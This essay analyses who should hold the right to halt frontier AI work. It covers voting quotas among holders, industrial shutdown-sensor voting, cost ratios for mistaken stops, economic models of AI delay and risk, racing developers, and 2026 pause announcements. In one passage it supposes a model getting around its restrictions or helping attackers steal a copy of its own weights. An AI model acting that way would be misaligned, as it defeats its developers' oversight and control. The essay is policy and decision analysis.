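If some holders are more reliable than others, the best rule weights each person's vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person is right. A holder who is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6, compared with 1.66 at 84% and 0.41 at 60%. One stop vote from the 99% holder therefore outweighs go votes from nine 60% holders or two 84% holders, but not from three 84% holders.

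The best expert should usually decide alone only if she is much more reliable than her colleagues. In a group of three with even prior odds and equally harmful errors, if two members are each right 84% of the time, the third should overrule them both only if she is right more than 96.5% of the time. Someone that reliable might deserve a personal right to halt work even if her colleagues don't. But a developer would need a long record of decisions with known outcomes to identify her.

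Confidence also varies from one decision to the next, and a vote does not record how confident each person is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that a person may cast the same vote when 51% sure as when 99% sure. Suppose the prior odds are even, one holder is 99% sure that the work is dangerous, and nine others, using separate evidence, are each 51% sure that it is safe. They would vote nine to one to continue, but combining their odds makes danger about 69 times as likely as safety.

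Asking people for probabilities and combining the strength of their evidence directly is better than taking a vote. Ben-Yashar and Danziger proved that a weighted vote is guaranteed to match this method only if each person's probability can take at most two values, or three if people can abstain. A person who reads a complicated test report can end up with almost any degree of confidence, so a vote will usually lose some information.

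In the bell-curve model with independent errors, ten holders who averaged their numerical estimates and chose the best cutoff would lose about a sixth as much as they would by voting with the best quota. But averaging works only if the estimates are well calibrated. An overconfident person who says 99% when she should say 70% can distort the result more than she could with a single vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) defend studying simple votes on the practical ground that people can rarely share everything they know.

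The quota may also change how people vote. Piezunka and Schilke's *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* describes how the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson tried to make more investments by letting a single committee member approve one. Members then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the intended effect. In the paper's experiments, people also gave their support less readily when fewer votes were enough to go ahead. Holders of a halt right might likewise become more cautious about objecting under a one-person rule. The calculations above would then overstate both the needless stops and the protection, because they keep each holder's behavior the same at every quota.

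### How automatic shutdown systems choose a quota

Engineers face the same choice when they design automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants and refineries. Sensors monitor a quantity such as pressure, and the system shuts down the process if enough of them signal danger. Engineers call this rule a voting arrangement. In a "one-out-of-two" arrangement, either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown. A sensor can fail by signaling a danger that isn't there, which can cause a *spurious trip*, or by missing a real one.

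Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), an engineering paper on such systems, compares four arrangements that use the same type of sensor. The table gives its figures, with spurious trip rates shown relative to a single sensor's.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Spurious trips, relative to one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 1 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.14% | 2 |
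| Two-out-of-two | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

Adding a second sensor that can shut down the plant on its own makes missed dangers much rarer but doubles the spurious shutdowns. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates spurious shutdowns but doubles the chance of missing a danger. Two-out-of-three voting does better than a single sensor on both measures. Compared with letting either of two sensors shut down the plant, it misses three times as many dangers but causes about a thousandth as many spurious shutdowns. Kenexis describes it as the most costly and complex of the four arrangements, but popular where a plant needs a high level of safety and can't tolerate frequent shutdowns.

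A group of people would gain much less from the same change. If each holder is right 84% of the time, moving from one-out-of-two to two-out-of-three would reduce needless stops only from 29% to 7%, and would raise missed dangers from 3% to 7%. False signals from a sensor are rare, and engineers can usually repair the sensor before another one fails, but two people reviewing the same difficult evidence can easily be wrong at the same time.

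Sensors also share causes of failure, such as a design flaw or a maintenance error. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) represents this with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that affect all the sensors at once. Kenexis' figures match the standard formulas for independent failures. If 5% of failures had a common cause, two-out-of-three voting would cause about 1/20 as many spurious trips as one sensor, instead of 1/520 as many.

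Shared causes of failure also reduce the advantage of one-out-of-two in catching real dangers. By the formula in *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of university course notes, the same 5% would raise the chance of missing a danger from 0.14% to about 0.3% for one-out-of-two, and from 0.43% to about 0.56% for two-out-of-three.

Spurious trips can also make a plant less safe. Ye explains that operators who stop trusting a shutdown system may bypass it, and that every unnecessary restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips. Ye notes that engineers often overlook this requirement because they focus on missed dangers. An AI developer with the same focus could overlook false alarms when granting halt rights, and repeated false alarms could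 lead managers to ignore the holders or take the right away.

The comparison with sensors works best when the people who hold the right to halt work are checking the same thing. Three sensors on one pipe measure the same pressure, so if one disagrees with the other two, it is probably faulty. A pressure sensor and a gas detector can disagree when both are working correctly, so outvoting the gas detector would be a mistake. A quota of two out of three makes sense for three people who have all read the results of the same safety test. If one person monitors security, another tests for dangerous abilities and a third reads the training logs, approval from two of them is little evidence of what the third has found, and the case for letting each of them stop the work alone is much stronger.

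## What does a mistaken stop cost compared with a mistaken continuation?

The best quota depends on the cost ratio, which the worked example set at 100 for illustration. The real ratio varies widely with how long the stop lasts and whether anyone can repair the harm from continuing. A six-month halt to a training run can easily cost a hundred times as much as a two-day halt to the same run.

Most of the losses from a stop occur whether or not the danger was real, since chips sit idle either way. The harm from a mistaken stop is therefore everything lost by stopping, while the net harm from a mistaken continuation is the damage it does minus the losses a stop would have caused.

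### What a stop costs

The most visible cost of a mistaken stop is idle compute and staff. It grows every day, but more slowly after the first week or two, because the developer can move chips and people to other work.

The second cost is delay to whatever good the model would have done. This cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the stop, as long as nothing else was holding the model up. If the model could not have been deployed for another week anyway because no data center was free, a two-day stop may not delay it at all.

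A stop can also use up a developer's lead over less careful rivals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes such a lead as time a developer can use for extra precautions while staying ahead, and puts current leads at a few months. A stop of a few days uses little of that time, but if a stop outlasts the lead, a less careful company may be first to build the most dangerous systems.

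Finally, a mistaken stop may lead people to take the next alarm less seriously. This depends more on the number of false alarms than on their length, although people will remember a long and public one. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can backfire, because people who see a pause come too early conclude that it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help. He gives no measurements. The nearest evidence comes from plant operators who bypass a shutdown system after too many spurious trips.

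A long stop may also cause AI to advance in a sudden jump when work resumes, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress. Short stops hardly raise this risk.

### What a mistaken continuation costs

The harm from a mistaken continuation can be mild, as when a model gets around its restrictions, somebody notices, and the developer repairs the damage. This harm grows the longer the model runs, so someone with the right to halt the work who lets it continue today can limit the harm if she is still able to stop it tomorrow. Other harms are harder to reverse. If a model helps attackers steal a copy of itself, the developer can restart its own systems but can't get the copy back. In the worst cases, many people die or humanity permanently loses control of AI, and stopping later doesn't help.

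In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what avoiding that last outcome is worth. He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

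Jones's main example assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade and that spending could eliminate up to half of that risk. Under those assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if people place no value on future generations. Jones grants that the Covid comparison is loose and that 4% may not have been the right amount. He also finds cases where spending nothing is best, mostly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

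At the same price of $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A single training run with even a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all therefore has an expected cost of $3.4 billion.

### A two-day stop and a six-month stop

Nobody has published an itemized cost for halting a frontier training run, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour and 500 staff who each cost $2,000 a day, for a total of $5.8 million a day. After ten days, the developer finds other uses for the chips and staff and recovers 80% of their value. The finished model would bring the world $20 million a day in benefits. The nearest rival is three months behind and less careful, and letting it take the lead would do $5 billion of harm. The loss of trust in later alarms would cost $30 million for a short stop and $300 million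 for a long one.

| Cost of the stop | Two days | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Idle compute and staff | $12 million | $255 million |
| Delayed benefits | $40 million | $3.6 billion |
| Lost lead | 0 | $5 billion |
| Less trust in the next alarm | $30 million | $300 million |
| Total | $82 million | $9.2 billion |

The six-month stop lasts 90 times as long as the short one and costs about 110 times as much. Loss of trust makes up more than a third of the short stop's cost but only 3% of the six-month stop's cost, which comes almost entirely from delay and the lost lead.

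Now suppose the run is dangerous. Continuing it has a 90% chance of causing a recoverable incident that costs $100 million and a 10% chance of causing a severe one that costs $10 billion, for an average of about $1.1 billion. There may also be a small chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The table's cost estimate for that catastrophe counts only American lives.

| Chance that a dangerous run ends in catastrophe | Cost ratio, two-day stop | Cost ratio, six-month stop |
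|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Never worth stopping |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 54 | Never worth stopping |
| 1 in 100,000 | 430 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42,000 | 370 |

If catastrophe is impossible, a two-day stop is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 7.5%, but a six-month stop is a mistake even if the danger is certain, because it costs more than the incidents it prevents. A six-month stop begins to be worthwhile when a dangerous run has more than about a 2.4-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe. No safety test can measure a probability that small, so people who agree about everything else could reasonably use very different cost ratios.

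The ratio also affects who should be able to order which kind of stop. In the earlier example of ten holders with independent errors, stopping should require three votes if the ratio is 42,000 and five if it is 370.

These figures overstate the case for the two-day stop, because it prevents the harm only if somebody finds the fault within two days or uses the time to arrange a longer stop. If that happens half the time, the ratios for the two-day stop fall by about half but remain far higher than those for a six-month stop.

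### The case for stopping on less evidence

Many people think that stopping should need less evidence than continuing. The argument has three premises: a developer can lift a stop, some results of continuing are irreversible, and waiting brings information. If so, a temporary stop keeps both choices open until the developer knows more, while continuing may close one of them for good. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a classic version of the argument in 1974, about building on wild land that nobody could later restore.

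In a simple two-period example, a training run has a 90% chance of being safe and worth 10, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and doing irreparable damage of 60. Continuing now is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 60) = 3 on average, and canceling is worth 0, so continuing is better if those are the only choices.

Suppose the developer can also wait a month to learn whether the run is dangerous, then finish it only if it is safe. The delay loses 2 in either case but avoids an expected loss of 6 from the damage. Waiting is worth (0.9 × 10) − 2 = 7, more than twice as much as continuing now.

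A holder in this position should call for a temporary stop even though her best estimate of the run's value is positive, so her threshold for stopping should be above zero. The month-long stop will turn out to have been unnecessary nine times out of ten, but it will still have been a good decision.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its harms are partly irreversible.

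### Testing the premises

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. People tend to give extra weight to immediate costs, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, so on each planned launch date the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay where there are several developers, and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body. In the example, waiting is better than continuing as long as the chance that the stop becomes permanent is below 44%. One company's halt to one run seems unlikely to reach that figure, but a treaty might.

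Another weakness of the premise about lifting stops is that the developer can restart the run but may not be able to regain its lead. If a month's delay lets a less careful rival move ahead, and this raises the harm of waiting from 2 to 6, waiting no longer has any advantage.

The second premise holds for only some work. If the developer could catch a dangerous run midway and limit the damage to 15 instead of 60, continuing under close watch would be worth 7.5, slightly more than the 7 from waiting. The argument is therefore stronger for steps like releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) than for a training run on isolated machines. Anyone can copy released weights, and the developer can't recall them.

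The premise about information fails most easily. In the example, waiting is better only if the developer has more than a one-in-three chance of learning the truth during the month. A developer that halts a run without deciding what to test, who will test it and which result would settle the matter may learn nothing. It then loses 2 and faces the same choice. Some dangers appear only when the model runs, so a complete halt could also prevent the developer from learning about them.

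*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models the value of safety tests. In the model, a developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and tests it each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth. In eight scenarios, the best use of these tests improved the expected outcome by 0.06% to 3.6% over choosing a fixed delay in advance. The tests lengthened the average delay by almost two years in one scenario and shortened it by about two in another. The gains are small partly because the model assumes infrequent and weak tests, and they depend on decision makers being willing to act on the results.

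Failures that would be tolerable alone can be serious together. If the month-long stop has a 60% chance of revealing the truth and a 20% chance of becoming permanent, waiting is worth about 3.3, barely more than continuing.

The option-value argument also assumes a single decision maker. If ten people can each stop the work, and all of them raise their thresholds for letting it continue because stops do little harm and are reversible, stops become much more common. In the bell-curve model, raising all ten thresholds from zero to +σ increases the chance that someone stops work worth +2σ from 21% to 82%. A cautious threshold makes sense for one person, but a group that adopts it needs to keep each stop short.

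### The cost of delaying AI itself

The losses discussed so far come from one developer halting one run. Stops could do far more harm if they delay much more capable AI, which might cure diseases and make everyone richer. Nick Bostrom, who helped name the unilateralist's curse, has estimated the losses from this kind of delay in two papers, which reach very different conclusions.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the stars in our part of the universe. On his most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than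 10 million years. At that rate, a six-month stop is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in two billion.

That conclusion depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom takes up that second view in his 2026 paper. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would let them live about 1,400 years if it went well. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. He also points out that about 170,000 people die every day. Over six months, that is 31 million deaths.

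That number is the most deaths that a six-month delay could cause. It assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, and that the stop would delay it by the full six months. A halt at one developer would probably delay it by much less. The 97% also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

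In the model, some delay is often best when waiting makes superintelligence safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and halves each year, the best delay is almost four years. If it starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is best.

The paper's formula can also be rearranged to show how much safety a stop has to buy. Delay is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls each year by more than

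m₀(1 − P) − m₁

where P is the current risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (2.5%) and m₁ is the rate with it (about 0.07%). With P at 20%, the risk must fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year. A six-month delay therefore has to reduce it by about one percentage point, and a two-day delay by about one in 10,000.

The six-month figure is about 20 million times the one in two billion implied by the 2003 paper. Two holders who agree on every fact about a long stop could still disagree about whether to call for it if only one of them counts future generations.

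In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk, strongly criticizes the 2026 paper for leaving out future people, whom many people alive today care about. He also doubts that most people would accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for a chance to live a thousand years, and thinks anyone taking such a gamble for humanity should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the comments on the paper's LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the paper's author replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse looking only at the interests of existing people.

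Despite its 97% figure, the paper itself also supports some stops. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. He therefore recommends moving quickly until the system is finished and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one scenario, highly capable AI is five years away, the risk from launching it today would be 20%, and safety work lowers that risk by 5% a year until the AI arrives. The best pause after that is about nine months. On this view, stops late in development are worth much more than stops to early research.

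### Economic models of growth and risk

Jones reaches more cautious conclusions when the benefit of AI is mainly higher income. In the simpler model in Jones's 2023 paper, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly (logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times the income. If it falls faster, society should use the AI for only four and a half years and accept a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI in either case.

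Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than higher incomes do. In Jones's second model, where the value of extra income falls faster, people should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite income. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. The most serious harm from a long mistaken stop would therefore probably be delayed medicine, and delaying an office assistant would matter much less than delaying a cure for cancer. Jones notes that his model leaves out safety research, which could make it best to wait until the risk is lower.

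Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a six-month pause to this model. AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the pause cuts that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most of the cases he tried, the pause made people worse off because it delayed the growth. The largest loss was about 0.4% of the value of the future, and the largest gain was 3.27%. The pause helped only when extra income kept much of its value and either the future counted heavily or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally.

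Accepting some risk of catastrophe can also be rational in other models. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. These models are all about when society should adopt advanced AI. A holder deciding whether to halt a run for two days faces a much smaller version of that question, since a two-day delay does little harm even in the models most favorable to speed.

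### If very capable AI is close

A mistaken stop does more harm when timelines are short. If the benefits are a year away instead of twenty, a delay is more likely to deprive people alive now of them. A three-month lead is also a larger share of the remaining time, and a developer that loses it may have no chance to recover. A false alarm does more damage because it can weaken the response to the next alarm, which may be the most important one.

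They also make a mistaken continuation worse. A more capable model can do more harm before anyone stops it, and fewer later reviews remain in which somebody could catch the mistake. Researchers will also have had less time to make the model safe. The scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* illustrate the last point. Suppose launching highly capable AI today would carry a 20% risk. If the AI is already available, the best pause before deployment is about 1.3 years. If it is 20 years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, the best pause is under four months, because most of the risk will be gone when the AI arrives.

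Short timelines probably make a mistaken continuation worse relative to a mistaken stop of a few days. A stop that short would still do little harm, while the incident it might prevent could be permanent rather than repairable. For a stop of six months, short timelines could shift the comparison in either direction. The stop might give researchers the time they need with a system that is almost ready to deploy, or it might let a less careful rival lead the last stage of development.

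## How does this bias compare with the one that arises when any developer can go ahead?

A halt at one developer leaves every other developer free to continue. If five companies could each build the same dangerous system, the world avoids it only when all five decline, so the company with the highest estimate of the work's value decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse in its original form, as in the geoengineering case. Inside a company where any one person can halt the work, the person with the lowest estimate decides instead.

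### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the two structures in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), a paper on public goods, which benefit a whole group no matter who pays for them. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the weakest contribution determines everyone's protection. In his opposite case, a ring of anti-missile batteries fires at one incoming missile, and only the best shot matters because a single hit is enough.

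If any one holder of the right to halt can stop a company's AI work, caution within the company is a best-shot good, because one worried holder is enough, but across the field it is a weakest-link good, because one incautious company is enough to build the system. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, such a field is a polyarchy, since any company can go ahead, and each company is a hierarchy, since every holder must let the work proceed.

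If each resident of an island builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, nobody gains from building higher than the lowest dike. Similarly, when a company is far more careful than its least careful rival, the rival undoes the extra protection. The comparison fits harms that need to happen only once, such as a worldwide loss of control. A company's caution still prevents ordinary accidents with its own models, whatever its rivals do.

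### Five developers with ten holders each

The bell-curve model can combine the two levels. Suppose five developers each consider the same work, and everyone's errors are independent, with typical size σ. At some developers one person decides, while at the others any one of ten people can halt the work.

| Developers with ten holders | Someone does dangerous work (V = −σ) | Nobody does good work (V = +σ) |
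|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 in 370 |
| 3 | 29% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 16% | 7% |
| 5 | 1 in 20 million | 38% |

When each of five developers has one decider, at least one developer does the dangerous work 58% of the time, although any given developer would do it only 16% of the time. If one developer gives ten people the right to halt work, the figure falls only to 50%, because the other four can still go ahead. If all five give ten people that right, the dangerous work almost never happens, but 38% of the time nobody does the good work.

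The first developer to adopt halt rights faces the worst trade-off. It then stops its own good work 82% of the time, and in nearly all those cases a rival does the work instead. Its adoption lowers the chance that someone does the dangerous work by 8 percentage points, compared with 16 for the last of the five developers to adopt.

The estimate in the row for four developers is probably too optimistic, because the last developer to hold out is unlikely to be typical. If it overrates the work by σ, it does the dangerous work 50% of the time, no matter how many people can halt work elsewhere.

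If every developer had halt rights, less good work would be lost if more holders had to agree before a project stopped. Suppose, as before, that a developer has ten holders who are each right 84% of the time, that the prior chance of danger is 5%, and that doing dangerous work is 100 times as harmful as losing good work. The best quota for a single developer is five. If five developers follow the same rule, and the world needs only one of them to do the good work, the best quota is three. At least one developer then goes ahead with about one in 14,000 dangerous projects, and all five stop about one in 2,700 good ones. The best quota is lower than before because every project now has five chances to go ahead, which makes dangerous work more likely to get through and good work less likely to be lost.

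These figures depend on up to fifty people making independent errors, but developers read much of the same research and run similar tests. If half the variance of each person's error is shared across the field, the dangerous work goes ahead 41% of the time instead of 58% when each of the five developers has a single decider. When each developer has ten people who can each halt the work, it goes ahead about once in 70 cases instead of once in 20 million.

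### Developers that race knowingly

The developers considered so far go ahead with dangerous work only because they misjudge the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that understand the danger and accept it because they fear a rival will win. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. A number called enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team considers a rival's safe success as good as its own, and at e = 1, as bad as a disaster.

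Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking is tempting whenever s − Δ exceeds s(1 − e), so the highest safety level at which the leader can hold its place is

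s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With e = 1, the same lead means a risk of 80%.

Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to narrow the gaps in capability between teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Because the teams can't make binding agreements, they mainly use that knowledge to work out how much safety to give up.

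This problem disappears if the teams share an aim, since at e = 0 every team chooses full safety. The curse remains, because teams with the same aim can still misjudge the danger. Real developers probably face both problems, and more accurate estimates would solve only the curse.

### Do the two biases cancel?

A company's bias towards stopping does not reliably offset the field's bias towards proceeding, because it affects only that company. One company's halt removes just one of the five chances for somebody to go ahead, and if that company was leading, a rival may take the lead.

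In the race model, the leader's departure can raise or lower the risk. Suppose e = 1 and the top three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so the risk is 70%. If it drops out, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the risk rises to 90%. But if the second team's capability is 0.8, the leader's departure widens the lead from 0.1 to 0.3, and the risk falls from 90% to 70%. When three or more teams have random capabilities, the two effects cancel out on average.

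The teams in that model differ only in capability, but the usual worry is that the rivals are also less careful. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if a careful company has about an 80% chance of a good outcome and its rivals have about 60%. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) expects that if the leaders pause, the trailing companies will catch up and everyone will take more risk.

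A company that can resume training needs less confidence that others will join its pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a company moves its staff to safety research and products, then resumes training if the others don't follow. Suppose a pause by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. With the commenter's numbers, a permanent stop is worthwhile only if it has at least a 57% chance of bringing the others along. If the company can resume, and a failed pause lowers the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points, a 12% chance is enough.

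A halt may also shrink the leader's lead less than it seems to, because the leader's work helps its followers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This argument applies to a slowdown across American companies, and it is weaker if one company halts while its American rivals keep publishing and releasing models.

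#### Setting an example

Another reply is that a careful company changes what its rivals do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead makes a company's example more powerful but also speeds up the field.

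Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example draws others into both the race for safer practices and the race for superintelligence. Amodei's evidence is also about practices that help a company recruit. A long halt is a far greater sacrifice than most such practices, so rivals that copied the less demanding ones might not copy a halt.

#### Informing governments and refusing to contribute

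A company that gives up money to stop may persuade a government more than a company that only issues warnings. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. This reason for stopping holds even if rivals carry on at first, but only if officials notice the halt and believe the explanation for it.

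Others think a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do, because it is responsible for its own part in the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who uses "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that careful companies must stop even if the race continues without them. Mowshowitz's argument may be decisive for people who think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, but people who judge actions only by their results will give it no weight of its own.

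In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. The dispute is mainly about what a careful company should do if both fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is uneasy with the idea that such a company should then stay ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) points out that each side in a conflict can believe it is the good one, and asks people to act in ways that would still work if everyone acted that way. In the race model, the risk is highest when every company has an e close to 1, meaning that each regards the others' success as nearly a disaster.

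### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is a real case of one developer holding back. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym's post quotes, Amodei says this first stage of training will start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

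A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is a sacrifice or an ordinary gap between models, which makes the delay weaker as an example to rivals or a signal to governments.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low.

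That estimate comes from a simulation of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Such forecasts often measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra training compute (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The estimate for Anthropic assumes that research continues during the delay, so the large run starts later but with better algorithms. If progress depended mainly on finishing that run, the loss would be closer to six weeks.

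METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counts 33 uncertain inputs in the simulation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used eight and forecast slower progress than the full version. By November, the evidence pointed to faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters inferred from newer METR estimates that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. The figure of two to three days is best read as a rough sign that the delay is short.

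If the figure is roughly right, the delay did little to hold back dangerous AI, but it also did little to help rivals. Critics of lone pauses can't easily claim both that this one achieved nothing and that it surrendered Anthropic's lead. The delay may still have cost the company sales by putting off its next product. Six more weeks of security work could also be useful even if capabilities arrive on almost the same date, and the forecast doesn't measure that benefit.

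A shorter wait can have a larger effect if a company repeats it. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models during its first 14 days. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

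Much larger delays require limits on the research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting companies to spending 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. One company could adopt such a cap alone, but it would then face the same problem as the first developer in the table.

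### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to link the developers' decisions. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. Researchers then study the danger and put precautions in place, and developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

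Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could agree in advance on when they would pause, they could hire one auditor to test all their models, or the law could require the tests and the pauses. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see legal obstacles, especially antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

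OpenAI and Anthropic each acted alone in the pauses of 2026, so those pauses don't fit this scheme. In the closest recent proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests "common limits" that developers commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to reach a concrete milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). One of the limits would use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training.

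In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay below the limit and still make its models much more capable. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure, though they think the limit would be better than nothing.

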